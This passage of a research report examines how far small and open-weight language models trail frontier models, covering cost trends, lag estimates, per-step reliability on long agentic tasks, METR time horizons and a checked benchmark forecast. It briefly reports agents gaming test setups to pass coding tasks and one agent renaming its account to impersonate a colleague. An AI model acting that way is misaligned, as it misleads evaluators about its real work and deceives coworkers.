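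None of these benchmarks consists of office work. The iterative coding tasks come closest to what an agent does. In the main example, Llama 3.3 70B matched GPT-4's June 2023 score at $0.0014 instead of about $0.60.

#### Why cost and parameter count diverge

Roodman and Bye's 13-fold yearly fall in cost does not by itself confirm the twelvefold yearly rise in density, because cost depends on several things besides size. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Serving software also improves, and competition reduces hosting companies' markups. Prices follow active parameters more closely than total parameters, and longer reasoning can cancel out the savings.

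According to Xiao and colleagues, the price of a million tokens from a GPT-3.5-level model fell by a factor of 267, from $20 in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024. By a rough calculation, density growth at their rate would reduce the necessary model size by a factor of 67 over those 20 months, and cheaper chips would lower the price by a further factor of about 1.9. That leaves a factor of about 2 for better serving software and lower margins. This split is plausible but unconfirmed, because neither OpenAI nor Google has published the sizes of the models being compared.

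*The Price of Progress* tries to isolate the effect of better algorithms by considering only open models, to limit the effect of competition, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. It estimates that better algorithms alone yield an improvement of about threefold a year, much less than the densing law would suggest if cost depended only on size. Longer reasoning is one likely reason for the difference, though the tests and dates also differ. Over the same period, the price of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because the models became larger and reasoned more.

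People who run models at home face a fixed memory limit instead of a price per token. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best Artificial Analysis index score from a model that can run on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months, doubling every 10.7 months. This rate is for the score rather than effective size, so it doesn't contradict a density that doubles every 3.5 months. Converting one rate into the other would require a curve showing how the index rises with model size.

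## How many months small models trail the frontier

Another way to compare small models with the frontier is to measure lag, the time between a frontier model first reaching a score and a small model matching it. If a frontier model first reached 50% on a benchmark in January and a small model did so in September, the lag was eight months.

Small models that trail the frontier by a constant number of months are not necessarily catching up. Suppose the best frontier model completes 20% of a benchmark's tasks in January 2025, 40% in January 2026 and 60% in January 2027, and small models follow exactly a year behind. Small models improve from 20% to 40% during 2026, but they start and end the year 20 points behind the frontier. If the frontier speeds up while the lag stays at a year, the gap in scores grows.

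For a new model released on date D, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates

lag = D − T

where T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model had at least the same score. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index. That matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. But Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, so anyone choosing a model that month faced a gap of 9 points. The formula looks backwards, and only later releases can show how long open-weight models will take to reach 60.

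### Models that run on one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that run on a single gaming graphics card trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. Its example was NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI capped model size at 40 billion parameters for this card and 28 billion for the older RTX 4090, assuming users compress the parameters to about half a byte each.

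For each of four measures, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the best small models' scores over time and another to frontier models' scores, then averaged the distance between the lines.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | A combination of tests, including the two question sets below | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 7.3 months |
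| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two anonymous answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

For example, a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B from July 2025 scored 53 on the index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 almost eight months earlier, and by July the frontier was at 68.

None of the four is a dedicated test of multi-step work, so these lags may not apply to agents. Agents also need more memory. Epoch AI allowed for 8,000 tokens of text, and notes that 20,000 tokens would more than double the memory the text takes up. By its figures, an RTX 5090 would then have room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters. (Newer designs such as Qwen's 27B models store long texts more compactly, so the limit is looser for them.)

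The Arena scores are the only sign that small models were closing the gap. They rose by 125 points a year for small models and 80 for the frontier. In August 2025 the best small model was 79 points behind GPT-5, which means users would prefer GPT-5 about 61% of the time. At those rates the gap would disappear in less than two years. However, people can like a model's answers even if it can't finish a long task. Epoch AI also cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

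Epoch AI has not published an update. Its list of work on the subject up to October 2026, *Open-weight models*, includes newer estimates for large open-weight models but none for gaming cards.

Two later results suggest that the old range of 6 to 12 months is still about right, though two models are weak evidence. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the small model was at least ten months behind. It was also 12 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was then six days old. On Artificial Analysis' index, Qwen3.8-27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 in August 2026, which puts it a little over five months behind.

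### Open-weight models of any size

The shorter lag of four months that people often quote is for open-weight models of any size, not small models specifically. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of these models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11.

The leading open-weight models are huge. Moonshot's Kimi K2 series, which included the highest-scoring open-weight model at the time, began with a model of about a trillion parameters. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). These models are too large to run on a gaming card, so the four-month figure doesn't directly measure how far small models trail the frontier.

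Epoch AI's rule for catching up is also generous. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model so far and finds the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculates the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores, and it counts an open-weight model as level with an older frontier model if the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of them. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model's best estimate must be higher than the frontier model's.

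Kimi K2.6 shows the effect of the stricter rule. It scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

Four months also seems too short given the size of the gap. Epoch AI compares an 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

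### One model with lags from three to seven months

GLM-5.2 isn't a small model either, at 753 billion parameters, but several teams tested it, and their results show how much the measured lag depends on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured its coding, science, mathematics and hacking skills in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combined four agent benchmarks covering command-line work, web research, banking and coding.

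| Source | Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched or passed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | All subjects together | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Four agent benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
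| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI's two results are the best test of whether the lag grows as tasks get longer, because the same team tested the same model on the same subject. Each short task requires a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a web page. The long task, a simulated attack called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across a company network of about 20 computers, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

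DeepSeek V4 Pro, another very large open-weight model, had the same problem. It did as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older, but did worse on the long attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was new.

AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for one step or because it fails to keep track of a long plan. If the cause is a missing skill, length matters only because a longer attack has more steps where the model can get stuck.

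### An agentic test of 72-billion-parameter models

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are far too large to show how small models do on long tasks. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, tested two smaller open-weight models, Qwen2-72B and Qwen2.5-72B. Xu and colleagues had also run both models in their simulated office.

METR reports an agent's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. Qwen2.5-72B had a horizon of 5.2 minutes (interval 2.2 to 10.8), about level with the original GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024, a lag of 18 months. Qwen2-72B, released three months before Qwen2.5-72B, had a horizon of only 2.2 minutes.

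Qwen2.5-72B looked much closer to the frontier on ordinary question sets. Cloutier and colleagues used four tests covering school mathematics, short programs, trivia and academic knowledge, and placed it "within striking distance" of GPT-4o, which was only four months older. But GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes, nearly twice as long as Qwen2.5-72B's.

The contrast suggests that a small model can lag several times longer on agentic work than on questions with a single answer. But the intervals for Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o overlap widely, and METR ran the two models in different scaffolds. METR also spent only about a day adapting its setup to each model, and unreliable hosting kept it from giving Qwen2.5-72B a larger token budget, which might have improved the model's performance.

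In the same METR tests, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's much larger R1 model had a horizon of 31 minutes, about level with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released seven months earlier. So in these tests the small open-weight model was more than twice as far behind as the large one.

There is no recent equivalent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has an update log that runs to May 2026, but the last open-weight model in it is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025.

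### Public and private benchmarks

A 2026 analysis of about 110 data points found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. Model developers can download the tasks in a public benchmark but not those in a private one. If the private results are right, public benchmarks understate the lag by almost half.

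The analysis divides each benchmark's scale into thresholds, usually 5 points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between a closed model first crossing it and an open-weight model doing so. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The method fails if nobody tested the model that would have crossed first, so the analysts discarded thresholds where this seemed likely. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of those judgements, and the analysts overruled some.

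The analysts warn that the way models are hosted may exaggerate the lag measured on private benchmarks. To keep their questions secret, the benchmarks' owners often run open-weight models through outside companies that promise not to store data. A host can introduce a subtle fault that lowers a model's scores, and the tester may not notice.

CAISI avoids this problem by downloading open-weight models and running them on its own cloud servers. To check its setup for DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond result. CAISI (2026) still found a large difference between benchmarks. V4 Pro was about level with models released two months earlier on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on the tests that CAISI had selected in advance.

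V4 Pro trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark (74% against 79%). The gap was 16 points on PortBench, a private test in which an agent rewrites a command-line program in another programming language (44% against 60%).

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8, and found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6.

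### How training towards a benchmark shortens the lag

A developer can raise a model's score on a public benchmark without improving the model as much at other work. Apart from contamination, one way is to build training tasks that closely resemble the benchmark, which Cloutier and colleagues describe as easy to do. Developers then train the model on these tasks with the same reinforcement learning that makes small models better agents. If the training tasks all involve the same kinds of command-line puzzles as the test, the model learns habits that suit those puzzles. Developers can also try several versions of a model and release whichever scores best.

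Suppose the frontier gains 2 points a month on a public benchmark, and a developer's special training adds 8 points to a small model's score there without improving it at anything else. The model's lag falls by four months on that benchmark but doesn't change on a private test of the same skill.

All developers do this to some extent, so it shortens the measured lag only if developers of open-weight or small models do it more. Epoch AI thinks this is plausible for open-weight models. One possible reason is that companies with fewer paying customers learn less from real use about which weaknesses to fix, and depend more on benchmark scores to attract attention.

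But public and private benchmarks can also differ in the skills they test. Several of the private benchmarks in the 2026 analysis test unusual kinds of reasoning, and open-weight models might do worse on those even if every question were public. CAISI's results also support this explanation. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on a set of hacking challenges that CAISI has made public, though CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from only part of the set. DeepSeek hadn't reported a result on those challenges, so it may have put less effort into that skill.

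The scaffold could also contribute to the measured lag. CAISI ran its agentic tests in one simple scaffold with a fixed token budget, so models trained in a different scaffold may be at a disadvantage. Developers have also had access to parts of some private benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, has had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That access could have raised closed models' scores and made the lag look longer than it is.

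Benchmark-specific training probably explains a good part of the difference, since PortBench and SWE-bench Verified both test coding and CAISI ran both itself. The share it explains is unknown. A cleaner test would use two sets of tasks written by the same people in the same way, with only one set published.

### Whether the lag is getting shorter

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and argue that the time open models take to catch up with closed ones has halved with each era. They measure how long an open model took to match an early closed model from each era. It took 8.5 months for the reasoning models that began with o1-preview, and 4.8 and 6 months for the agentic models that began with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

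The result rests on only three eras and depends on where each begins. The lag is also measured only until an open model passes the early closed model, however far the frontier has advanced by then. For example, Claude Fable 5 was already out when GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2. The benchmarks are also public, although Cloutier and colleagues favoured newer ones to limit memorisation. They report that Kimi K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their combined measure, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work.

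Other evidence on whether the lag is shrinking is mixed. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026. In October 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 7 months on its hacking index. Its estimate of the general lag was three months for January 2023 through October 2025 and four months in early 2026. In the comparison of public and private benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since.

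The lag for open-weight models could fall to zero without small models catching up, because some open-weight models are very large. In July 2026, Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of website coding. Kimi K3 has about 100 times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B.

Developers can pass on some of a large model's ability by distilling it into a small model, but less of it survives as the small model shrinks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists the results of distilling DeepSeek R1 into Qwen models of several sizes:

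| Model | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model trails its teacher model by less than 5 points on MATH and by 24 points on AIME, a harder mathematics competition.

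## From a few scores to a trend line and a forecast

Llama 3.1 70B completed 3 of the 175 office tasks, and Llama 3.3 70B completed 12. Meta released the two models 136 days apart. If growth is exponential, these numbers give a doubling time:

doubling time = days between releases × ln(2) / ln(ratio of the scores)

The ratio is 4, so the doubling time is 136 × 0.693 / 1.386 = 68 days. But the counts are so small that the ratio is very uncertain. The standard error of its natural logarithm is about

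√(1/3 − 1/175 + 1/12 − 1/175) = 0.64

which gives a 95% interval of 1.15 to 14 for the ratio. The doubling time could therefore be as short as 36 days or as long as 680, almost two years.

Even if the scores were exact, they would not determine the shape of the curve. Three simple curves pass through both points, and they give very different dates for when a 70-billion-parameter model would complete most of the benchmark.

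| Curve through the two scores | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth in the success rate | June 2025 | August 2025 |
| Straight line in the log-odds | August 2025 | March 2026 |
| Straight line in the success rate | January 2028 | December 2030 |

The exponential curve passes 100% before the end of August 2025, which is impossible. The other two curves are possible, but they reach 90% almost five years apart, and two scores aren't enough to choose between them.

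### How small errors add up over a long task

Suppose a task takes L steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and a single failed step makes the whole task fail. The agent then completes the task with probability p^L. The table shows a hypothetical series of models in which each generation makes half as many errors per step as the one before.

| Success per step | 10-step tasks | 50-step tasks | 150-step tasks |
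|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 22% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 47% |
| 99.75% | 98% | 88% | 69% |

The models improve at the same pace throughout, but on 150-step tasks the second generation completes more than four times as many tasks as the first, while on 10-step tasks progress seems to be slowing to a stop. A success rate depends on the length of the benchmark's tasks as well as the quality of the model, so its growth on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its growth on another.

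If every office task took 20 steps, about the average for both 70-billion-parameter Llama models, completing 3 tasks would correspond to 82% success per step, and completing 12 would correspond to 87%. Cutting the error rate per step by a third would be enough to complete four times as many tasks. These percentages only illustrate the mechanism, because real tasks vary in length and agents can recover from many mistakes.

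### Two 8-billion-parameter models over 50 steps

In *When Is Smaller Greener?*, Siraj and Barbati (2026) measured per-step reliability in 15 open-weight models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. In their order task, the agent keeps the running total of a customer's order. At each step, a tool result gives the amount of one order line and whether to add or remove it, and the agent replies with the new total. Every model worked through the same 15 orders of 150 steps. A task of L steps counts as a success if the first L totals are all correct.

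Their harder tools task has the same structure, but the agent must make the one correct change to a customer's account at each step. About half of the customer's requests depend on an earlier one, such as a request for more mugs in an order mentioned before. The tools return only "ok" after each change, so the agent has to remember the state of the account.

The table shows their per-step estimates for three models, with 95% intervals, and the success rates that p^L implies for 50 steps.

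| Model and task | Reliability per step | Implied success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, order task | 0.9905 (0.9841 to 0.9948) | 62% (45% to 77%) |
| Qwen3 8B, order task | 0.9980 (0.9948 to 0.9995) | 90% (77% to 98%) |
| Qwen3.8 27B, order task | 0.9995 (0.9974 to 1.0000) | 98% (88% to 100%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tools task | 0.9533 (0.9241 to 0.9736) | 9% (2% to 26%) |
| Qwen3 8B, tools task | 0.9476 (0.9150 to 0.9704) | 7% (1% to 22%) |
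| Qwen3.8 27B, tools task | 0.9878 (0.9797 to 0.9933) | 54% (36% to 71%) |

On the order task, the newer Qwen3 8B leads Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size, by less than one percentage point per step but by 28 points over 50 steps. On the tools task, Llama 3.1 8B is slightly ahead, though the intervals overlap almost entirely. A trend based on the order task alone would therefore exaggerate the newer model's advantage.

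The formula assumes that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, which is only approximately true. Several mid-sized models made their errors later than a constant rate implies, so their measured success rates differed from the formula's predictions by 30 to 45 percentage points at some task lengths. Llama 3.1 8B also made its errors late in the order task, so 62% is probably too low for it.

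### Larger models last longer

Solving the formula for L gives the longest task that an agent completes with probability s:

L = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes half of all 69-step tasks. At 99.5% it completes half of all 138-step tasks, and at 99.75% half of all 277-step tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to argue that single-step tests make progress look slower than it is. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% looks trivial on such a test but doubles the length of task the model can handle.

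Another experiment tested whether larger models stay accurate for more steps even when they don't need more knowledge or a better plan. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The models were Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion.

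All but the two smallest models almost always got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Within each family, larger models stayed accurate for much longer. A small model can therefore match a large one on short tasks and still be far behind on long ones, so a benchmark of short tasks may make small models seem to have caught up before they have.

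The absolute numbers depend heavily on the task. On the order task, which also involves keeping a running total, Qwen3 8B's per-step estimate implies a 50% chance of getting through about 346 steps. The main visible difference is that models are given each amount in the order task, while those in the 2025 experiment first had to look it up in the dictionary.

Sinha and colleagues also found that a model makes more mistakes when it sees its own earlier ones. They edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, and accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters had this weakness too, but Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones.

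This effect can't explain why the models failed so early, because an attempt fails at the first mistake. It matters more for real work, where an agent could still notice and repair an error. Even when the models reasoned, larger ones lasted longer before failing than smaller ones.

### What later studies found about long tasks

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models, including Llama 3.3 70B, at several task lengths. In the most agentic task, the agent follows a hidden chain, inspecting each item to learn where the next one is, so it can't plan the route in advance. The table gives success rates for four of the models.

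| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

At two steps, size makes no difference among these four models. At eight, the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate has collapsed, while the other three still succeed most of the time. The comparison at 16 steps is much less certain. Every percentage is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on 15 attempts. With so few, a 0% result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 20%, and the 671-billion-parameter model's lead over Llama 3.3 could easily be chance.

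Llama 3.3's scores don't fit a constant error rate. A model that completes 67% of 8-step tasks should complete about 44% of 16-step tasks, and its chance of failing all 15 attempts at that length would be about one in 7,000. Across the whole study, the constant-error formula, p^L, fit best of three candidate curves for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But in long runs the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, so the curve is a convenient summary of the scores but doesn't describe how the agents fail.

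Size explained only a modest part of the differences in per-step reliability, which had a correlation of 0.36 with the logarithm of parameter count. Mittal also found that shortening the conversation history made agents fail sooner, whereas Sinha and colleagues found that removing old turns helped. Both findings can be true, because removing earlier text gets rid of distracting mistakes but may also delete something the agent still needs.

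*Beyond pass@1* (2026) also reports that success falls faster than independent errors would imply, and attributes this to positive correlation between errors. Correlation alone would have the opposite effect. If 1% of runs went wrong at every step and the rest never did, the average error rate would be 1% per step, but the agent would complete 99% of tasks of any length. For success to fall faster, the error rate has to rise as the task goes on.

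An agent can complete longer tasks if it corrects its own errors. If it makes an error in 1% of steps but catches and repairs half of those errors, its effective error rate is 0.5% and it can handle tasks twice as long. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents fail on long tasks because they rarely catch or reverse an early mistake, not because they make mistakes more often.

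*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 95 failed runs. The error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and the sample has no successful runs for comparison. In one example from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent its last 81 turns waiting for a reply. Xu and colleagues describe an agent taking a similar shortcut.

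*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law" and is cautious about what should replace it. Many runs go either well or catastrophically wrong, and researchers can't yet predict which. The formula is still good enough to show why equal improvements in a model can produce unequal jumps in its success rate.

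### Log-odds and partial scores

Using log-odds solves one problem with success rates, because a straight line in log-odds approaches 100% without ever passing it. Log-odds also stretch the scale near both ends, where a small change in the success rate can reflect a large change in ability. But a straight-line trend in log-odds is still an assumption. In the table of imaginary models above, the same improvement per step from the first generation to the second raises log-odds by 0.98 on 50-step tasks and by 1.72 on 150-step tasks.

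Partial scores use more of the information in each attempt. Llama 3.1 70B won 11.3% of the available points per task and Llama 3.3 won 18.7%, which gives a doubling time of 187 days instead of 68. This measure is probably steadier because it doesn't depend on a handful of fully completed tasks. But the task writers decided how many points each checkpoint is worth, so twice the points doesn't necessarily mean twice the useful work.

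### Time horizons

METR's time horizon puts agents on a scale of human working time. METR collects tasks, records or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each, and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the probability of success is one half. The log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of t.

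A horizon has no upper limit, so it can keep doubling as long as METR can find longer tasks. It is also easier to interpret than a percentage on an unfamiliar benchmark. But a horizon doesn't mean that the agent reliably does everything a person could do in that time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays a post with METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and only 25 minutes at 80%. If every minute of human work carried the same risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be 44 minutes. It is probably shorter because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty.

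#### The scale between 2 and 30 minutes

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) makes the most important criticism for small models. It reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

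The 72-billion-parameter Qwen models fall in this flat region. Their horizon rose from 2.2 to 5.2 minutes in three months, which would be a doubling time of about two and a half months. On Fithian's curve, a small improvement in the model could produce that rise. The same problem affects the 18-month lag between GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B, because small differences in ability here can become large differences in horizon, and therefore in the estimated lag.

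#### How robust the trend is

The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed human attempts and tasks with only a guessed time. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ. An error that affects all models equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The analysis couldn't test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also change the slope.

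The choice of period matters more. In the August 2025 post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer history. Over a year, the fastest of these rates multiplies the horizon by 6.5 and the slowest by 3.3.

METR has also had trouble keeping its tasks hard enough. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and revised its estimates. A month later, a progress report by METR (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting a modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The correction affected older models less, so it changed the slope of the trend line.

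*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) illustrates how saturation complicates forecasting. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within two months, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. But the 95% interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from slightly longer than Opus 4.5's horizon to more than ten times as long.

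METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that depends on judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A time horizon based on coding tasks may therefore not apply to office work without a clear right answer. There is also no recent series of time horizons for small models.

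### How benchmarks and selection bend a trend

Some benchmark tasks are impossible because of missing files or faulty scoring programs. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, and a model improves from completing 80% of the valid tasks to 95%. Its measured score rises from 72% to 85.5%. In log-odds, that is about half of the true improvement, so progress appears to slow as the model nears an unknown ceiling of 90%.

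Scoring programs that agents can fool have the opposite effect. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that over 15% of tasks in five major command-line benchmarks have this weakness. In the paper's own benchmark of very long programming tasks, agents tried to exploit the test setup in 13.8% of runs. If an old model legitimately completes 2% of a benchmark's tasks, and a new one legitimately completes 8% and passes another 10% with a trick, the score rises ninefold instead of fourfold.

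A trend line that switches scaffolds halfway could show a generation's worth of progress without any change in the model. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) measured about 33% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. The difference is 1.2 in log-odds, close to the 1.4 of Llama's jump from 3 tasks to 12, though the benchmarks differ.

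Many trend lines also include only the best model at each date, which favours lucky scores, as with record densities. If ten equally good models were each run once, and chance typically moved each score by 1.5 percentage points, the highest score would be about 2.3 points above their true level, even with no progress. It is better to follow each developer's successive models separately and compare the slopes.

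### A forecast from February 2025

Pimpale and colleagues made one of the few forecasts of agent performance that we can now check. They predicted that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the strongest public scaffolds.

Their method has two stages. A straight line first predicts a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena from its release date. (Elo ratings, which come from chess, summarise how often users prefer one model's answers to another's.) An S-shaped curve then converts the rating into a benchmark score:

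rating = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × rating + b))

They fitted the line only to models that had the highest rating when they were released, and the S-shaped curve to all the models they had tested. Because they used ratings as an intermediate step, they could also use models with no score on the benchmark to estimate how fast models improve.

#### The backtest

To choose a method, they tested each one on past data. They sorted 38 models by date, divided them into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the next one. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for the best models on six question-answering benchmarks. The "general factor" is a single number that summarises a model's scores across several benchmarks.

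| Intermediate measure | From release date | From training computation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 points | 11.9 points |
| Elo rating | 9.5 points | 19.7 points |
| General factor | 8.2 points | 10.5 points |

Forecasting from date and the general factor worked best, but calculating the factor requires scores that many leading models lacked, so the forecast was based on Elo instead. The backtest was too weak to support that forecast. Some test periods covered only two months, while the forecast extended almost a year ahead, and none of the six benchmarks involved an agent.

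The simple-scaffold forecast is based on runs of 17 models, each given a command line, a Python tool and a file editor, and limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens per attempt. The other forecast adds the best results from public leaderboards.

#### What happened

The simple-scaffold forecast was much too low. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, measured 79% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, in one simple scaffold with a fixed token budget. This was 25 points above the forecast, and a few weeks' difference in date is too small to explain the gap. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method didn't account for the new reasoning models and might therefore be too conservative.

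The 87% forecast did better. It was for the highest public score in any scaffold, which the government testers weren't trying to reach, so their 79% is only a minimum for that score. Progress in 2025 seems to have been slightly behind the predicted path. In a reply on tdo's page, Aaron Staley put the best score in August 2025 at 75%, while a straight line in log-odds from 62.2% to 87% would have been at about 80%. Staley was comparing the score with a different forecast, the 85% that the scenario *AI 2027* had expected by the end of that month. An error of 5 to 8 points would be within the typical error of the backtest.

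The small Qwen models make the forecast for simple scaffolds look even more cautious. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best models of any size to reach 90% with simple scaffolds in January 2028, and their curve passes through roughly 62% in April 2026. Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model released that month, scored 67.8% with the simple scaffold mini-swe-agent.

### Forecasts for small models

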